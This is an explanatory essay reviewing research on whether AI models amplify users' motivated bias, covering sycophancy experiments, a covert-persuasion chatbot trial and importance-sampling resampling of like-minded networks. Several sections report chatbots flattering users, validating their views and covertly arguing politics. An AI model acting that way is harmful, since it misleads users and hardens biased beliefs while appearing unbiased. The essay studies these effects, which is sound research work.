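An assistant has broader knowledge than any circle of friends. It can look up what happened to trade on streets in other towns, which would give the resident evidence that does not depend on what her neighbours want. Glickman and Sharot found that people also learn from accurate algorithms. In a task about moving dots, working with an algorithm that was always right reduced the average error in people's own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. Whether the resident benefits in the same way depends on whether the assistant finds relevant studies and gives them more prominence than her friends' posts.

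An assistant also has no stake in the parking. When friends read and repeat one another's views, their shared wish biases those views again each time, which is how the modelled dot network reached about 62%. If an assistant collected each friend's view before they talked and reported it once, the resident would stop at 59.7%. This advantage disappears if the assistant's training rewards agreement, because a tendency to please then biases the assistant as a wish would.

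Finally, one model may serve both the drivers and the cyclists. It gives both groups similar general knowledge, so it could draw them toward the same conclusion where separate circles would have reinforced opposite ones. Personalisation weakens this effect by making the answers differ. A shared model can also spread the same mistake to both groups. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) had 25 simulated people, all run on the same small language model, discuss contested topics for ten rounds. In 98 of 108 runs, the groups ended with less variety of opinion than the same characters working alone, and in 53 runs every character that still held a position was on the same side. Even alone, the characters lost an average of 44% of their initial spread of opinion. The characters were simulated, but if real residents posted answers from one assistant, a council could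 similarly mistake the model's influence for independent agreement between drivers and cyclists.

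## What agreeable or slanted answers do to users' beliefs

A slanted answer adds to the resident's bias only if she believes it. Premise 4 is that she takes the answer at face value, and premise 5 is that she ends up more biased than she would have been alone. Researchers have tested both premises on people who talked to chatbots that agreed with them, flattered them or quietly argued with them. None of these chatbots drew on a user's friends, and the results seem to conflict. In some experiments, agreeable chatbots hardened people's opinions, but in another, a measurably sycophantic chatbot brought the opinions of people with opposite leanings closer together.

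### Chatbots that validate political views

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first, as described in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026), 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and their certainty before and after a short chat with GPT-4o. The researchers told the chatbot to validate participants' views in one group and question them in another. A third group used GPT-4o without such instructions, and a control group talked to it about owning dogs and cats.

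Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that a validating chatbot made users' views more extreme by 2.68 percentage points and raised their certainty by 4.04. A questioning chatbot made views less extreme by 2.28 points. GPT-4o without instructions had no significant effect on extremity, although the researchers had expected one.

The third experiment separated the effect of facts from that of validation. Some chatbots supported or challenged the participant's view with facts, while others only validated or disagreed with it. People who talked to the supportive chatbot ended up with more extreme views than people who talked to the challenging one, but only when the chatbots gave facts. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the chat.

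An assistant that draws on a user's friends could present one-sided facts without flattering anyone, and one-sided facts seem to be what changed people's views in the experiment. For example, it could quote three real complaints about the cycle lane to the resident and leave out a shopkeeper's sales figures. However, the experiment compared supportive facts with opposing ones, so part of the difference may come from opposing facts softening some people's views.

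Rathje and colleagues also found that people saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. This is some of the most direct evidence for premise 4, since a user who sees no slant in an answer has no reason to correct for it.

In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, 1,968 people talked to GPT-4, which was instructed to strengthen their views on issues such as housing and immigration, to weaken them, or to discuss something non-political. The weakening conversations lowered people's confidence in their beliefs for up to 21 days, but the strengthening ones had no detectable effect. This may be because people who already hold a firm view have little room to become firmer. The gains that Rathje and colleagues found were also small, so the two results differ little.

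### Being told that one is in the right

Most people who have quarrelled with someone would like to hear that they behaved well. Advice about quarrels is therefore more relevant to motivated bias than a question about gun control, where a person's opinion may have little to do with what she wishes were true. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on such advice with 2,405 people.

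In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from Reddit posts. Reddit users had judged the person in each dispute to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken that person's side. Participants read either a reply that affirmed their behaviour or one that agreed with the Reddit verdict. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a flattering or non-flattering chatbot over eight turns. All participants then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows how ratings on a seven-point scale differed after flattering replies.

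| | Conviction of being in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, first experiment | +2.07 (62% higher) | −1.34 (28% lower) |
| Imagined dispute, second experiment | +1.55 (43% higher) | −1.04 (21% lower) |
| Real dispute, live chat | +1.03 (25% higher) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that after non-flattering replies, 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault in letters to the other person, compared with 50% after flattering ones.

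In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. The label made no significant difference, and neither did a warmer, more human style in the first experiment. But flattery had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser objective. The researchers did not control who formed that impression, so it may not have caused the stronger effect. The finding fits premise 4, because a reader who thinks an adviser is objective has less reason to discount the advice.

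Flattering replies may also influence users partly through what they leave out. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a preprint of the same work, reports an exploratory analysis in which flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view. An answer about the cycle lane that never mentioned cyclists would have a similar gap.

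None of the three experiments included people who received no advice, so they can't show whether flattery amplified bias. In the live chat, people rated themselves about 4 out of 7 on average after non-flattering advice and about 5 after flattering advice. If they would have rated themselves 4 without any advice, flattery made them more self-righteous, which is amplification. If they would have rated themselves 5, flattery changed nothing and the non-flattering chatbot made them humbler. Either effect would matter to a company choosing between the two chatbots.

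### Opposite leanings that moved closer together

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included the missing comparison. They had about 1,500 Americans each make ten decisions from a set of 30, which ranged from investing money and estimating a tax bill to rating a policy that raises both incomes and prices. In one decision, participants had $3 and chose how much to send to a stranger, who would probably receive double the amount.

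Before each final decision, participants said which way they were leaning, for example toward sending little or a substantial amount. They then went straight to the decision or first chatted with one of two chatbots for up to four minutes. One chatbot was designed to be about as agreeable as ChatGPT, and the other had an extra instruction to help participants feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it. Each participant went through all three conditions on different decisions, in random order.

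The researchers measured sycophancy by listing the considerations for and against each choice and counting how many the chatbot raised on each side. They measured its effect as the gap between the average choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. An assistant that reinforces leanings should widen this gap. The table gives the gap in standard deviations of the choices people made without a chat.

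| | No chat | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considerations that supported the user's leaning | n/a | 62% | 77% |
| Gap between people with opposite leanings | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The ordinary chatbot favoured the user's side, yet it narrowed the gap between people who had leaned toward higher choices and those who had leaned toward lower ones by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. The two groups moved toward each other by almost the same amount. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap was about the same as without a chat. The added sycophancy therefore did influence people, but only enough to cancel the narrowing. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82% had predicted that the ordinary chatbot would push people apart.

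The estimates pointed to this narrowing in 25 of the 30 tasks, and they did not differ significantly between moral and other decisions or between questions with and without a correct answer. Where there was a correct answer, people who had used the ordinary chatbot made smaller errors than people who had not. They also became more confident that they had chosen well. Greater confidence after a chat is not always a sign of bias, since these people had on average moved away from their first leaning.

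#### How a biased adviser can still inform

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and correct for it. Suppose the evidence on a question should change a user's log-odds for her preferred answer by −0.5, but an assistant habitually shades its account by 0.4 in her favour. Its account then implies a change of −0.1. If she knows the usual shading, she subtracts 0.4 and recovers the −0.5. If a new version shades its account by 0.8 and she still subtracts 0.4, she changes her log-odds by only −0.1 and learns much less from the same evidence.

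This would explain why the ordinary chatbot informed people while the unusually flattering one did not. It would also explain why people who used AI at least weekly converged more than less frequent users, although frequent users may just be better at getting useful information from a chatbot. The experiment did not test the correction directly. Alternatively, people's own first thoughts may be even more one-sided than the chatbot. Someone who has thought of four reasons for her leaning and one against it would hear a more balanced case from an assistant if 62% of the considerations it gave supported her side.

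Neither explanation is very reassuring in the resident's case. She could learn from long experience that assistants flatter people, but the slant of her friends' posts changes from one question to the next. Her friends may exaggerate the harm of a cycle lane but be reliable about the local school, so no single correction would work for both topics.

The experiment's considerations also came from a model's general knowledge. If a chatbot that favoured the user's side had drawn only on people who shared the user's wish, even its opposing points might have been weaker.

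The gap between leanings is also an imperfect measure of motivated bias. If an assistant made every driver expect a slightly larger fall in trade, regardless of their first view, the gap between the drivers would stay the same while their shared bias grew. The experiment tests whether an assistant pushes people further toward their initial judgement, and in many of its tasks people had no obvious reason to want a particular answer.

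### How both sets of results can hold

Most of the apparent conflict disappears once each agreeable chatbot stands next to the condition that the researchers compared it with.

| Study | Agreeable chatbot | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathje and colleagues | GPT-4o without instructions | Chat about pets | No significant change in extremity |
| Rathje and colleagues | Told to validate | Chat about pets | More extreme and more certain views |
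| Cheng and colleagues | Flattering | Non-flattering chatbot | Stronger conviction of being right |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Similar to ChatGPT | No chat | Opposite leanings moved closer |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Told to be more sycophantic | No chat | No detectable change |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Told to be more sycophantic | Similar to ChatGPT | Opposite leanings stayed further apart |

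In every study in the table, making a chatbot more agreeable pushed people toward their existing position. Using an ordinary chatbot instead of none did not have this effect on political attitudes or choices. An ordinary assistant can therefore be worse than a less agreeable one but still better than no assistant.

The strength of the instruction also matters. A chatbot told to validate users agrees with them more than most users' chatbots do, and the slant that the Princeton researchers found in real ChatGPT accounts was only about a tenth of a standard deviation. Cheng and colleagues' flattering model is a partial exception, because it endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial systems do. Commercial systems may well be especially agreeable about quarrels. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, though Maier and colleagues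 object that most of the human answers came from Reddit, where people tend to be argumentative.

The difference between attitudes and choices explains less. Conlon and Schwardmann included unpaid decisions, among them support for a policy, and flattery changed what Cheng and colleagues' participants wrote to the other person. Still, a paid decision gives people a reason to listen to unwelcome information, and affirmation from an AI left real donations unchanged in Maier and colleagues' own experiment. Identity may be more important. Conlon and Schwardmann allow that sycophancy could have stronger effects on questions tied to people's identity, and suggest politics and conflicts between people as likely examples. A dispute over parking, in a town where drivers and cyclists already see each other as rivals, might be another.

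Users may want some agreement from a chatbot without wanting ever more of it, which could explain why the studies seem to disagree about what users like. People preferred validating chatbots to disagreeable ones in Rathje and colleagues' experiments, and Cheng and colleagues' participants trusted the flattering model more. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, which already agreed with them. If so, companies would gain only so much by making chatbots more agreeable. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 102 other models and found that all of them favoured the user's side, with no significant trend since 2024.

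### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Most of these experiments used a single session on a topic the researchers chose. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what a slanted assistant does when people use it for their own purposes. They built a general chatbot, let people get used to it for four weeks, then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to different versions for another eight weeks.

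One version of the chatbot argued against the user's earlier opinion on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by about 1 percentage point with covert argument, which could be due to chance, and by about 21 points with the open conversation.

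The covert chatbot had less effect partly because it had few chances to bring up basic income. It did so in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never saw the policy mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Its mentions were also weak, with an estimated effect of 0.068 standard deviations on people who did receive the argument, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. When the covert version raised the policy, the sentences that named it typically totaled 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat.

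The first of these limits applies to any assistant with a political slant, including one that leans toward the user's views. People who rarely ask about politics will not often encounter the slant. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures that put politics, public policy and social issues at under 6% of American conversations with its assistant Claude in late September 2026. A slanted assistant may therefore have few chances to change most users' political beliefs in most weeks.

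The resident, however, has asked about the lane herself, and the whole answer is about it, so a smaller test that the same team ran before the main experiment fits her situation better. Paid participants discussed social media with the chatbot, which was instructed either to present social media more positively or to give a balanced account of its advantages and disadvantages. The positive version made attitudes more favourable by 0.17 standard deviations. If attitudes follow a bell curve, the average person who heard the positive account was more favourable than about 57% of those who heard the balanced one. Three weeks later, the difference was still 0.10 standard deviations. This is evidence that a slanted answer can change beliefs about the question under discussion, although the slant here was the same for everyone, whatever they already thought.

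The main experiment is weaker evidence about a slant toward the user's existing view, because its chatbot argued against that view. An agreeable slant might have a larger effect because people are less likely to notice it. Participants who used the covert version were somewhat more likely to say that the chatbot seemed biased and was trying to persuade them, and were less inclined to keep using it, whereas Rathje and colleagues' participants saw validating chatbots as unbiased. The effect could also be smaller, because people who already hold a view have less room to move toward it, as the failed attempt to strengthen political attitudes suggests. The figure of 0.034 is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the effect of an assistant that agrees with the user.

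A slant toward each user's view could also polarise the town without changing its average opinion. A personalised assistant might lean toward its user on every contested subject she raises, and the small effects could add up to a larger one that an experiment on one policy would not detect.

### The trial that is missing

Nobody appears to have given an ordinary assistant the political or social context of some users but not others, and then compared the two groups' beliefs. Several experiments come close, but each differs in an important way.

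*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) varied personalisation most directly. The researchers asked 992 people to talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot remembered earlier conversations, a second group's had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third group's had no information about the user. How close participants felt to the chatbot and how useful they found it depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. Personalisation did affect how people sought advice and shared information, but the researchers did not measure political beliefs.

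Longer-term evidence on sycophancy has the same limit. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, reports five studies, one of which followed a sample of Americans for three weeks, and finds that agreeable AI changed how people approached their closest relationships. That could affect the resident's circle indirectly, if she talked less to friends who might disagree with her.

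Other trials did combine personal information with contested questions, but they had the chatbot make arguments rather than report what a user's friends think. In the debates that Jiang and colleagues ran, the model was given some participants' backgrounds and opinions and had to argue against those participants. Akbulut and colleagues also cite work by Hackenburg and others in which tailoring political arguments to people's demographics or initial attitudes had only a small effect on persuasion.

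*Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) describes an experiment with 1,265 people around the 2024 American presidential election. The model tailored its messages to people's profiles, and their beliefs became more accurate when it was present. But it had safeguards to keep its information accurate. The result shows that personalised answers need not mislead people, but not what happens when the information itself comes from a like-minded circle.

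*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) tested a chatbot with a party identity and a position that either matched or defied what participants would expect from that party. Conversations that defied expectations, such as disagreement from the participant's own side, reduced polarisation. The resident might likewise pay more attention to a fellow driver who supports the lane than to another cyclist who does. But this chatbot acted as a partisan and did not report the opinions of anyone the participant knew.

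## How resampling reduces bias in a network

An assistant that draws on the resident's friends could pass on less of their lean by resampling their views, giving more weight to views that are under-represented in her circle. Hardy and colleagues designed this method for social media feeds and tested it with the dot task.

### Importance sampling

Resampling uses importance sampling, a statistical technique for learning about one population from a sample of another. Suppose half the adults in the resident's town drive, but a pollster can interview only 100 people at an office park, 80 of whom drive. Sixty of the drivers and 5 of the 20 non-drivers expect the cycle lane to reduce trade, so 65% of the sample expects trade to fall.

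To correct for the location, the pollster weights each person by their group's share of the town divided by its share of the sample. A driver gets a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and a non-driver gets 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. The 60 drivers who expect a fall count as 37.5 people and the 5 non-drivers as 12.5. That makes 50 out of a weighted total of 100, so the estimate for the town is 50%.

In general, each observation x gets the weight

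w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

where p(x) is its probability in the target population and q(x) its probability in the population that supplied the sample. Dividing every weight by their sum makes them add up to one. According to the review *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021), physicists first used the method in 1950, to estimate how often nuclear particles penetrate a shield.

When the two populations match, every weight is 1. *The Wasserstein cost of Importance Sampling* (2026) explains that estimates become less accurate as the populations diverge. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) derives it. The pollster's 100 interviews are about as informative as 64 from a random sample of the town. If 98 of the 100 people had been drivers,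 the interviews would have been only about as informative as 8, because half of the estimate would have depended on two people.

The method also requires that anything that could appear in the target could also appear in the source, which *On importance sampling and independent Metropolis-Hastings with an unbounded weight function* (2024) states as a formal assumption. For example, a pollster who met only drivers could not recover the opinions of non-drivers by giving the drivers different weights.

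### The algorithm

In the dot task, the source is a group of players who all want to see the same colour, and the target is a population with no overall preference. Players differ in how biased they are, so the algorithm uses a separate source probability for each person. After each wave of eight players, the algorithm takes three steps.

1. **Estimate biases and evidence.** The algorithm fitted a simplified version of the model from the first experiment, in which the log-odds of choosing green are γ + β. Here β is the player's bias toward green and γ is the evidence for green on that screen. It estimated each player's β from all 16 of her judgements and each screen's γ from 224 judgements of it.
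2. **Weight each judgement.** It divided the probability of the judgement for someone with no bias (β = 0) by its probability for the player who made it.
3. **Redraw.** It drew eight judgements from the original eight, with chances proportional to their weights. It could draw the same judgement more than once, and it made a new draw for every player in the next wave.

None of these steps uses the correct answer. If players who want green and players who want blue both tend to choose green on a screen, the model attributes their agreement to the dots. If one player chooses green much more often than others who judge the same screens, the model attributes the difference to her bias. The algorithm therefore preserves any mistake that everyone shares. If green dots looked brighter to all players, for example, the model would treat the illusion as evidence.

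The players' answers alone cannot establish what counts as zero bias, because adding 0.3 to every player's bias and subtracting 0.3 from every screen's evidence would leave all the model's predictions unchanged. Hardy and colleagues could set the target to zero because they had recruited equal numbers of people paid for green and for blue, whose biases should cancel on average. If all the players had wanted green, the model would have attributed most of their shared bias to the dots, and resampling would not have removed it from the tallies.

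The team suggests that in other settings the target could be the population's average bias. In places where most people drive, that average could itself lean toward what drivers want.

The algorithm therefore needs information from outside the circle, although it shows only judgements from inside it. The team fitted the model to players from both green and blue networks. An assistant with access only to posts by the resident's friends could not use this method to separate their shared wish from the evidence.

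### A worked example

Suppose eight people each have a bias of 0.5 toward green, the dots give no evidence either way, and six of the eight choose green. Each had a 62.2% chance of choosing green and a 37.8% chance of choosing blue, while an unbiased person would have a 50% chance of each. A green judgement therefore gets a weight of 0.50/0.622, or 0.80, and a blue judgement gets 0.50/0.378, or 1.32.

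The six green judgements have a total weight of 4.82 and the two blue ones 2.65, so green has 64.5% of the weight. A redrawn set of eight therefore contains about 5.2 greens on average instead of 6. The same calculation for other splits gives the following results.

| Greens among the original eight | Average number of greens after resampling |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 5.2 |
| 7 | 6.5 |
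| 8 | 8.0 |

Without any evidence, eight people with this bias would choose green 4.98 times on average, so five greens are about what their wish alone would produce. Resampling turns that tally into an even split. In log-odds, it subtracts the shared bias of 0.5 from the tally, whatever the dots show, as long as both colours appear in it. A careful reader would make roughly the same correction. A player can then take the tally at face value (premise 4) and still avoid most of her predecessors' bias.

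The algorithm gives every player's judgements the same average weight, however biased the player is. In the example, a player has a 62.2% chance of making a judgement with a weight of 0.80 and a 37.8% chance of making one with a weight of 1.32, so her average weight is exactly 1. A strongly biased player's judgement gains weight when it goes against her wishes and loses weight when it matches them, much as a driver's prediction that the lane will help the shops is more persuasive than a cyclist's. In the experiment, the algorithm passed on different players' judgements at similar rates.

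Redrawing adds some randomness, so although the average in the example falls to 5.2, about one viewer in six would see seven or eight greens, more than the original six. This is one reason to make a separate draw for each viewer, as the team did. If everyone in a wave saw the same unlucky draw, it would push all their answers in the same direction.

Salahshour, Bhargava and colleagues (2026), in *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition*, tested how much it matters whether people share such random errors. They asked 600 people, in groups of four, to estimate a room's temperature over 25 rounds while seeing one another's earlier estimates. In some groups, the software altered each estimate separately for each viewer. In others, it altered each estimate once, so every viewer saw the same error. The groups with shared errors spent more rounds clustered around a wrong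 value. An assistant could avoid this problem by reporting the weighted share, 64.5% in the example, instead of making a draw.

### When nobody disagrees

If all eight people choose green, every judgement has the same weight. Every redrawn set then contains eight greens, because the algorithm can redraw only the judgements that people made. This happens even though, in principle, the source meets the requirement described above, since each person might have chosen blue.

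With a bias of 0.5 and no evidence, all eight people choose green only about 2% of the time, so this limit hardly matters. Resampling lowers the average tally from 4.98 to 4.13, which removes about 87% of the surplus over an even split. But if each person has a 90% chance of choosing green, all eight do so 43% of the time, so the method fails most often in the most biased circles.

Resampling also becomes erratic when bias is this strong, because one person's answer can sharply change what the next viewer sees. If seven of these strongly biased people choose green and one chooses blue, the blue judgement gets nine times the weight of a green one, and the next viewer sees an average of 3.5 greens out of eight, a narrow majority for blue. If the eighth person had also chosen green, the viewer would have seen eight greens.

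The dot players saw only a count, so they could not tell that several blue judgements were copies of one. An assistant would look broken if it quoted the same friend's post four times. If it paraphrased the post four times instead, it would suggest support that does not exist, and the resident might count one supporter as four, an example of correlation neglect. The assistant could avoid the duplication by giving the post more prominence or by stating that only one friend in eight supports the lane.

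### The test in like-minded networks

To test resampling, Hardy and colleagues recruited 2,464 people for a second experiment. Every player earned a bonus for dots of one colour. Some worked alone, some saw the previous wave's judgements unchanged, and some saw them after resampling. Players who saw judgements did not know whether they had been resampled.

Each condition had seven green and seven blue networks. Everyone in a network wanted the same colour, so the tallies needed no recoding and the experiment is a more realistic test of a like-minded circle than the first one.

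| | Alone | In a network | In a network with resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements shown that matched the player's bonus colour | none shown | 56.4% | 50.8% |
| Judgements shown that were correct | none shown | 62.3% | 64.0% |
| Chose the bonus colour | 54.0% | 56.7% | 54.5% |
| Correct overall | 57.4% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Correct when the bonus colour had more dots | 61.4% | 69.7% | 66.6% |
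| Correct when it had fewer | 53.4% | 56.3% | 57.6% |

The figures for the displayed judgements come from the preprint by Hardy and colleagues. The last two rows follow from the two above them, because each colour had more dots on exactly half of the screens.

The network raised the share of bias-aligned choices by 2.7 percentage points, and resampling reduced that increase by 2.2 points. The reduction is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006), but its size is uncertain, with a confidence interval from roughly 0.7 to 4 points. The remaining 0.5-point gap between resampled players and people working alone could be due to chance, although it came close to statistical significance in a preregistered version of the analysis.

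Players who saw resampled judgements also kept most of the benefit of learning from others. They were 4.7 points more accurate than people working alone and 0.9 points less accurate than players in ordinary networks. The 0.9-point difference could be due to chance, but the true loss could also be about two points.

The last two rows show where that small difference came from. Compared with an ordinary network, resampling lowered accuracy by about three points on screens where the truth suited the players and raised it by about one point on the others. This is what one would expect from removing a bias, because the bias helps people when the answer they want is correct.

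The result also fits the model of how players use a tally. In an ordinary network, 56.4% of the judgements shown matched the player's wish, which is about 0.51 more of the eight than an even split would give. With the social weight from the first experiment (α = 0.232), that surplus should raise bias-aligned choices by about 2.9 points, and the much smaller surplus after resampling should raise them by about 0.4. The actual increases were 2.7 and 0.5 points. Players seem to have responded to the tallies similarly in both kinds of network, and resampling worked by changing what the tallies contained.

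### When the most biased people are heard most often

On social media, people with strong views often post more than others. A driver who is furious about losing her parking might write ten posts while a neighbour who mildly supports the lane writes none. A third experiment by Hardy and colleagues, with 960 people and 40 networks in each condition, imitated this imbalance. The chance that a player's judgement reached the next wave was proportional to the size of her estimated bias, so a judgement from someone with twice the bias was twice as likely to be passed on.

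The algorithm corrected for this by dividing each judgement's weight by both the player's chance of being heard and the probability of her judgement. The experiment had only two waves. People in the first worked alone, and people in the second saw the first wave's judgements.

| | Alone | Most biased heard most often | The same, with resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the bonus colour | 52.7% | 57.6% | 54.0% |

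A single step of skewed transmission raised bias-aligned choices by 4.9 points, and resampling removed 3.6 of those points. Accuracy was about the same with resampling (59.9%) as without it (59.4%).

The design does not separate the effect of correcting for the shared wish from the effect of showing less from the people who posted most. A condition that showed everyone's views equally often, with no other correction, would have separated the two. The test also favored the algorithm, because the team used the same estimates of bias to create the skew and to undo it. A platform would know how its ranking system selects posts, but it would have to estimate how each user's opinions affect how often she posts.

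### Larger and more unequal networks

Players in these experiments saw everyone in the previous wave of their network, but on social media a few accounts reach far more people than the rest. So the team simulated networks of 64, 128 and 256 people in which some had many more followers than others. Each simulated person saw the judgements of eight others and judged the same screens eight times. The team tried three degrees of inequality in follower numbers at each network size and ran 100 sets of simulations for each of the nine combinations. Resampling reduced bias in all nine and slightly raised accuracy.

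These simulations test the effect of network structure but not of psychology, because the simulated people all followed the model fitted to the first dot experiment and so took tallies at face value. Each simulation also included a green and a blue network, which gave the algorithm the opposed groups it needs to locate zero bias.

Hardy and colleagues suggest that resampling might also correct for the extra visibility that the friendship paradox gives to well-connected people. Charness and colleagues provide some support for this idea with an experiment in which some participants saw the choices of the whole network instead of only those of their neighbours. In the first ten rounds, participants who saw only neighbours chose numbers that averaged 1.09 above the best response to the whole network, on a scale from 0 to 30, while those who saw everyone were off by only 0.03. Thirty rounds of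 experience did not remove the error among participants who saw only neighbours.

Importance sampling is a simple correction when an assistant can't show everyone. A person with four connections appears in four friendship lists, so her choices should get a quarter of the weight given to those of someone who appears in one. In the sparser of the two networks that Charness and colleagues used, the average person had 2 connections, but the average entry in a friendship list had 2.5. Weighting each entry by one divided by its number of connections brings the average back to 2. This works across the network as a whole but not for everyone in it, because eight of the 20 positions had only one neighbour, and weighting can't make a single neighbour representative.

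*Beyond the Wisdom of the Crowd* (2026) derives a formula for the average error that a network's structure causes in people's perceptions, even if nobody in it is biased, and checks the formula against survey data. Such a formula could help a platform judge when its users need a correction.

Bartley, Burghardt and Lerman (2024), in *Bias Reduction in Social Networks through Agent-Based Simulations*, tested a different correction on a much larger simulated network of about 173,000 users. Each user either had or lacked some trait, such as an opinion, and was more likely to "like" posts by users of the same type. The researchers compared how common the trait appeared in several kinds of feed with how common it really was. Two feeds that used machine learning to predict likes showed users with the trait too rarely. A feed that chose posts to offset differences in users' connectedness came much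 closer to the trait's true frequency, but so did a feed that chose posts at random.

Hardy and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test resampling on feeds that rank posts by engagement, a gap this study partly addresses. It suggests that such ranking can distort what users see and that simple methods can reduce the distortion. But the simulated users had fixed opinions, so the results apply only to what users see, not to what they believe. A random selection from a like-minded circle would also keep the circle's lean, which resampling aims to remove.

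### From dots to disputed topics

No independent team appears to have repeated the resampling experiments since Hardy and colleagues published them in December 2023. The evidence that resampling changes people's judgements therefore comes from one team and one task. The team cautions that its networks were small and simple and that resampling may work less well on topics tied to identity.

Proma, Baten and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Role of Randomization on Belief Rigidity in Online Social Networks*, asked 163 people to rate statements about spending money on climate change, read three other participants' ratings and reasons, and then revise their own ratings if they wished. Some mostly saw people with similar views, while others saw a more random selection. Those who mostly saw similar views changed their ratings 22.9% of the time, compared with 27.4% for those who saw the more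 random selection, a difference that could be due to chance.

Ratings tended to move toward those of the people shown, and this tendency was about equally strong in both groups (correlations of 0.34 and 0.31). A different sample of views could therefore move opinions in a different direction even if people did not change their minds more often. But participants kept their original rating about three-quarters of the time, and the study did not measure whether anyone became less biased. When participants chose whom to follow, those in the randomised group still preferred people who agreed with them. A resident who could choose her assistant's sources might also undo the correction by choosing people who agree with her.

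Some misperceptions may also remain even with a perfect sample. Giese and Hoffmann (2023), in *Socializing social sampling models*, asked 104 first-year students in one friendship network about their own behaviour and that of their peers. The students misjudged both what was normal in their year and their own friends' behaviour. If the resident misremembers what her friends think, or assumes that those who say nothing agree with her, correcting the sample of posts will not fully correct her impression.

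The algorithm may also mistake knowledge for bias. All the dot players judged screens with the same numbers of dots, so a player who kept choosing green when others did not was probably biased. The resident's friends do not all have the same evidence. One friend may predict a fall in trade on every question about cycle lanes because a lane cut her own shop's takings. Her pattern of answers would look like that of a driver who strongly wants to park, so the algorithm would give her warnings less weight. To tell her apart from such a driver, an assistant would have to consider the reasons people give as well as the side they take.

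Estimating each friend's bias would be difficult in any case. The algorithm had 16 answers from every player to the same set of questions, whereas most of the resident's friends have probably posted about the lane once or not at all. Hardy and colleagues suggest estimating people's political lean from the links they share that have a known liberal or conservative slant. That might work for national politics, where people share many such links, but it would reveal less about a local parking dispute, in which liberal and conservative drivers may want the same outcome.

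## Whether broader samples of views change minds in feeds, search and chat

Resampling reduced bias when people saw tallies of one another's judgements about dots. The resident sees views about the cycle lane in an assistant's answers, in search results and in her feed. Researchers have broadened the range of views people see in all three, though few tried to make those views representative of a stated population.

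### An assistant that samples from the user's own idea

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) is the closest test in chat, and it treats sycophancy as a sampling error. A user tells the assistant what she thinks, and the assistant replies with an example. An unbiased assistant ignores her opinion and draws the example from the world as it is, while a sycophantic one draws it from the world as it would be if she were right. The user doesn't know the sycophantic assistant's examples are biased, so she updates by Bayes' rule as if they all came from the real world.

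Suppose the resident is 60% confident that the lane will cut trade, and that a finding from another town has a 60% chance of pointing to the true answer. She voices each opinion with a probability equal to her confidence in it. A sycophantic reply then points to a fall in trade 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), which raises her confidence to 69%. The other 48% of the time, it lowers her confidence to 50%. Her average confidence is still 60%. Batista and Griffiths prove that the average stays the same in general, so across many users such conversations produce no progress toward the truth.

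A single user can do worse than the average. If the resident keeps voicing the same opinion, the examples keep coming from the same imagined world. After 25 findings, typically 15 for her view and 10 against, she would be 92% confident that trade will fall, whether or not it will. If trade will not fall, 25 findings from the real world would typically include 10 for her view and 15 against, and would reduce her confidence to 16%. As in Chandra and colleagues' model, the user can be misled without wanting a particular answer (premise 1).

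### Finding a rule with random examples

Batista and Griffiths tested the argument with 557 people and a puzzle that psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Players saw the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and tried to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "goes up by two". A chatbot running GPT-5.1 then showed them two more sets of numbers, one at a time. After each set, players stated a rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct.

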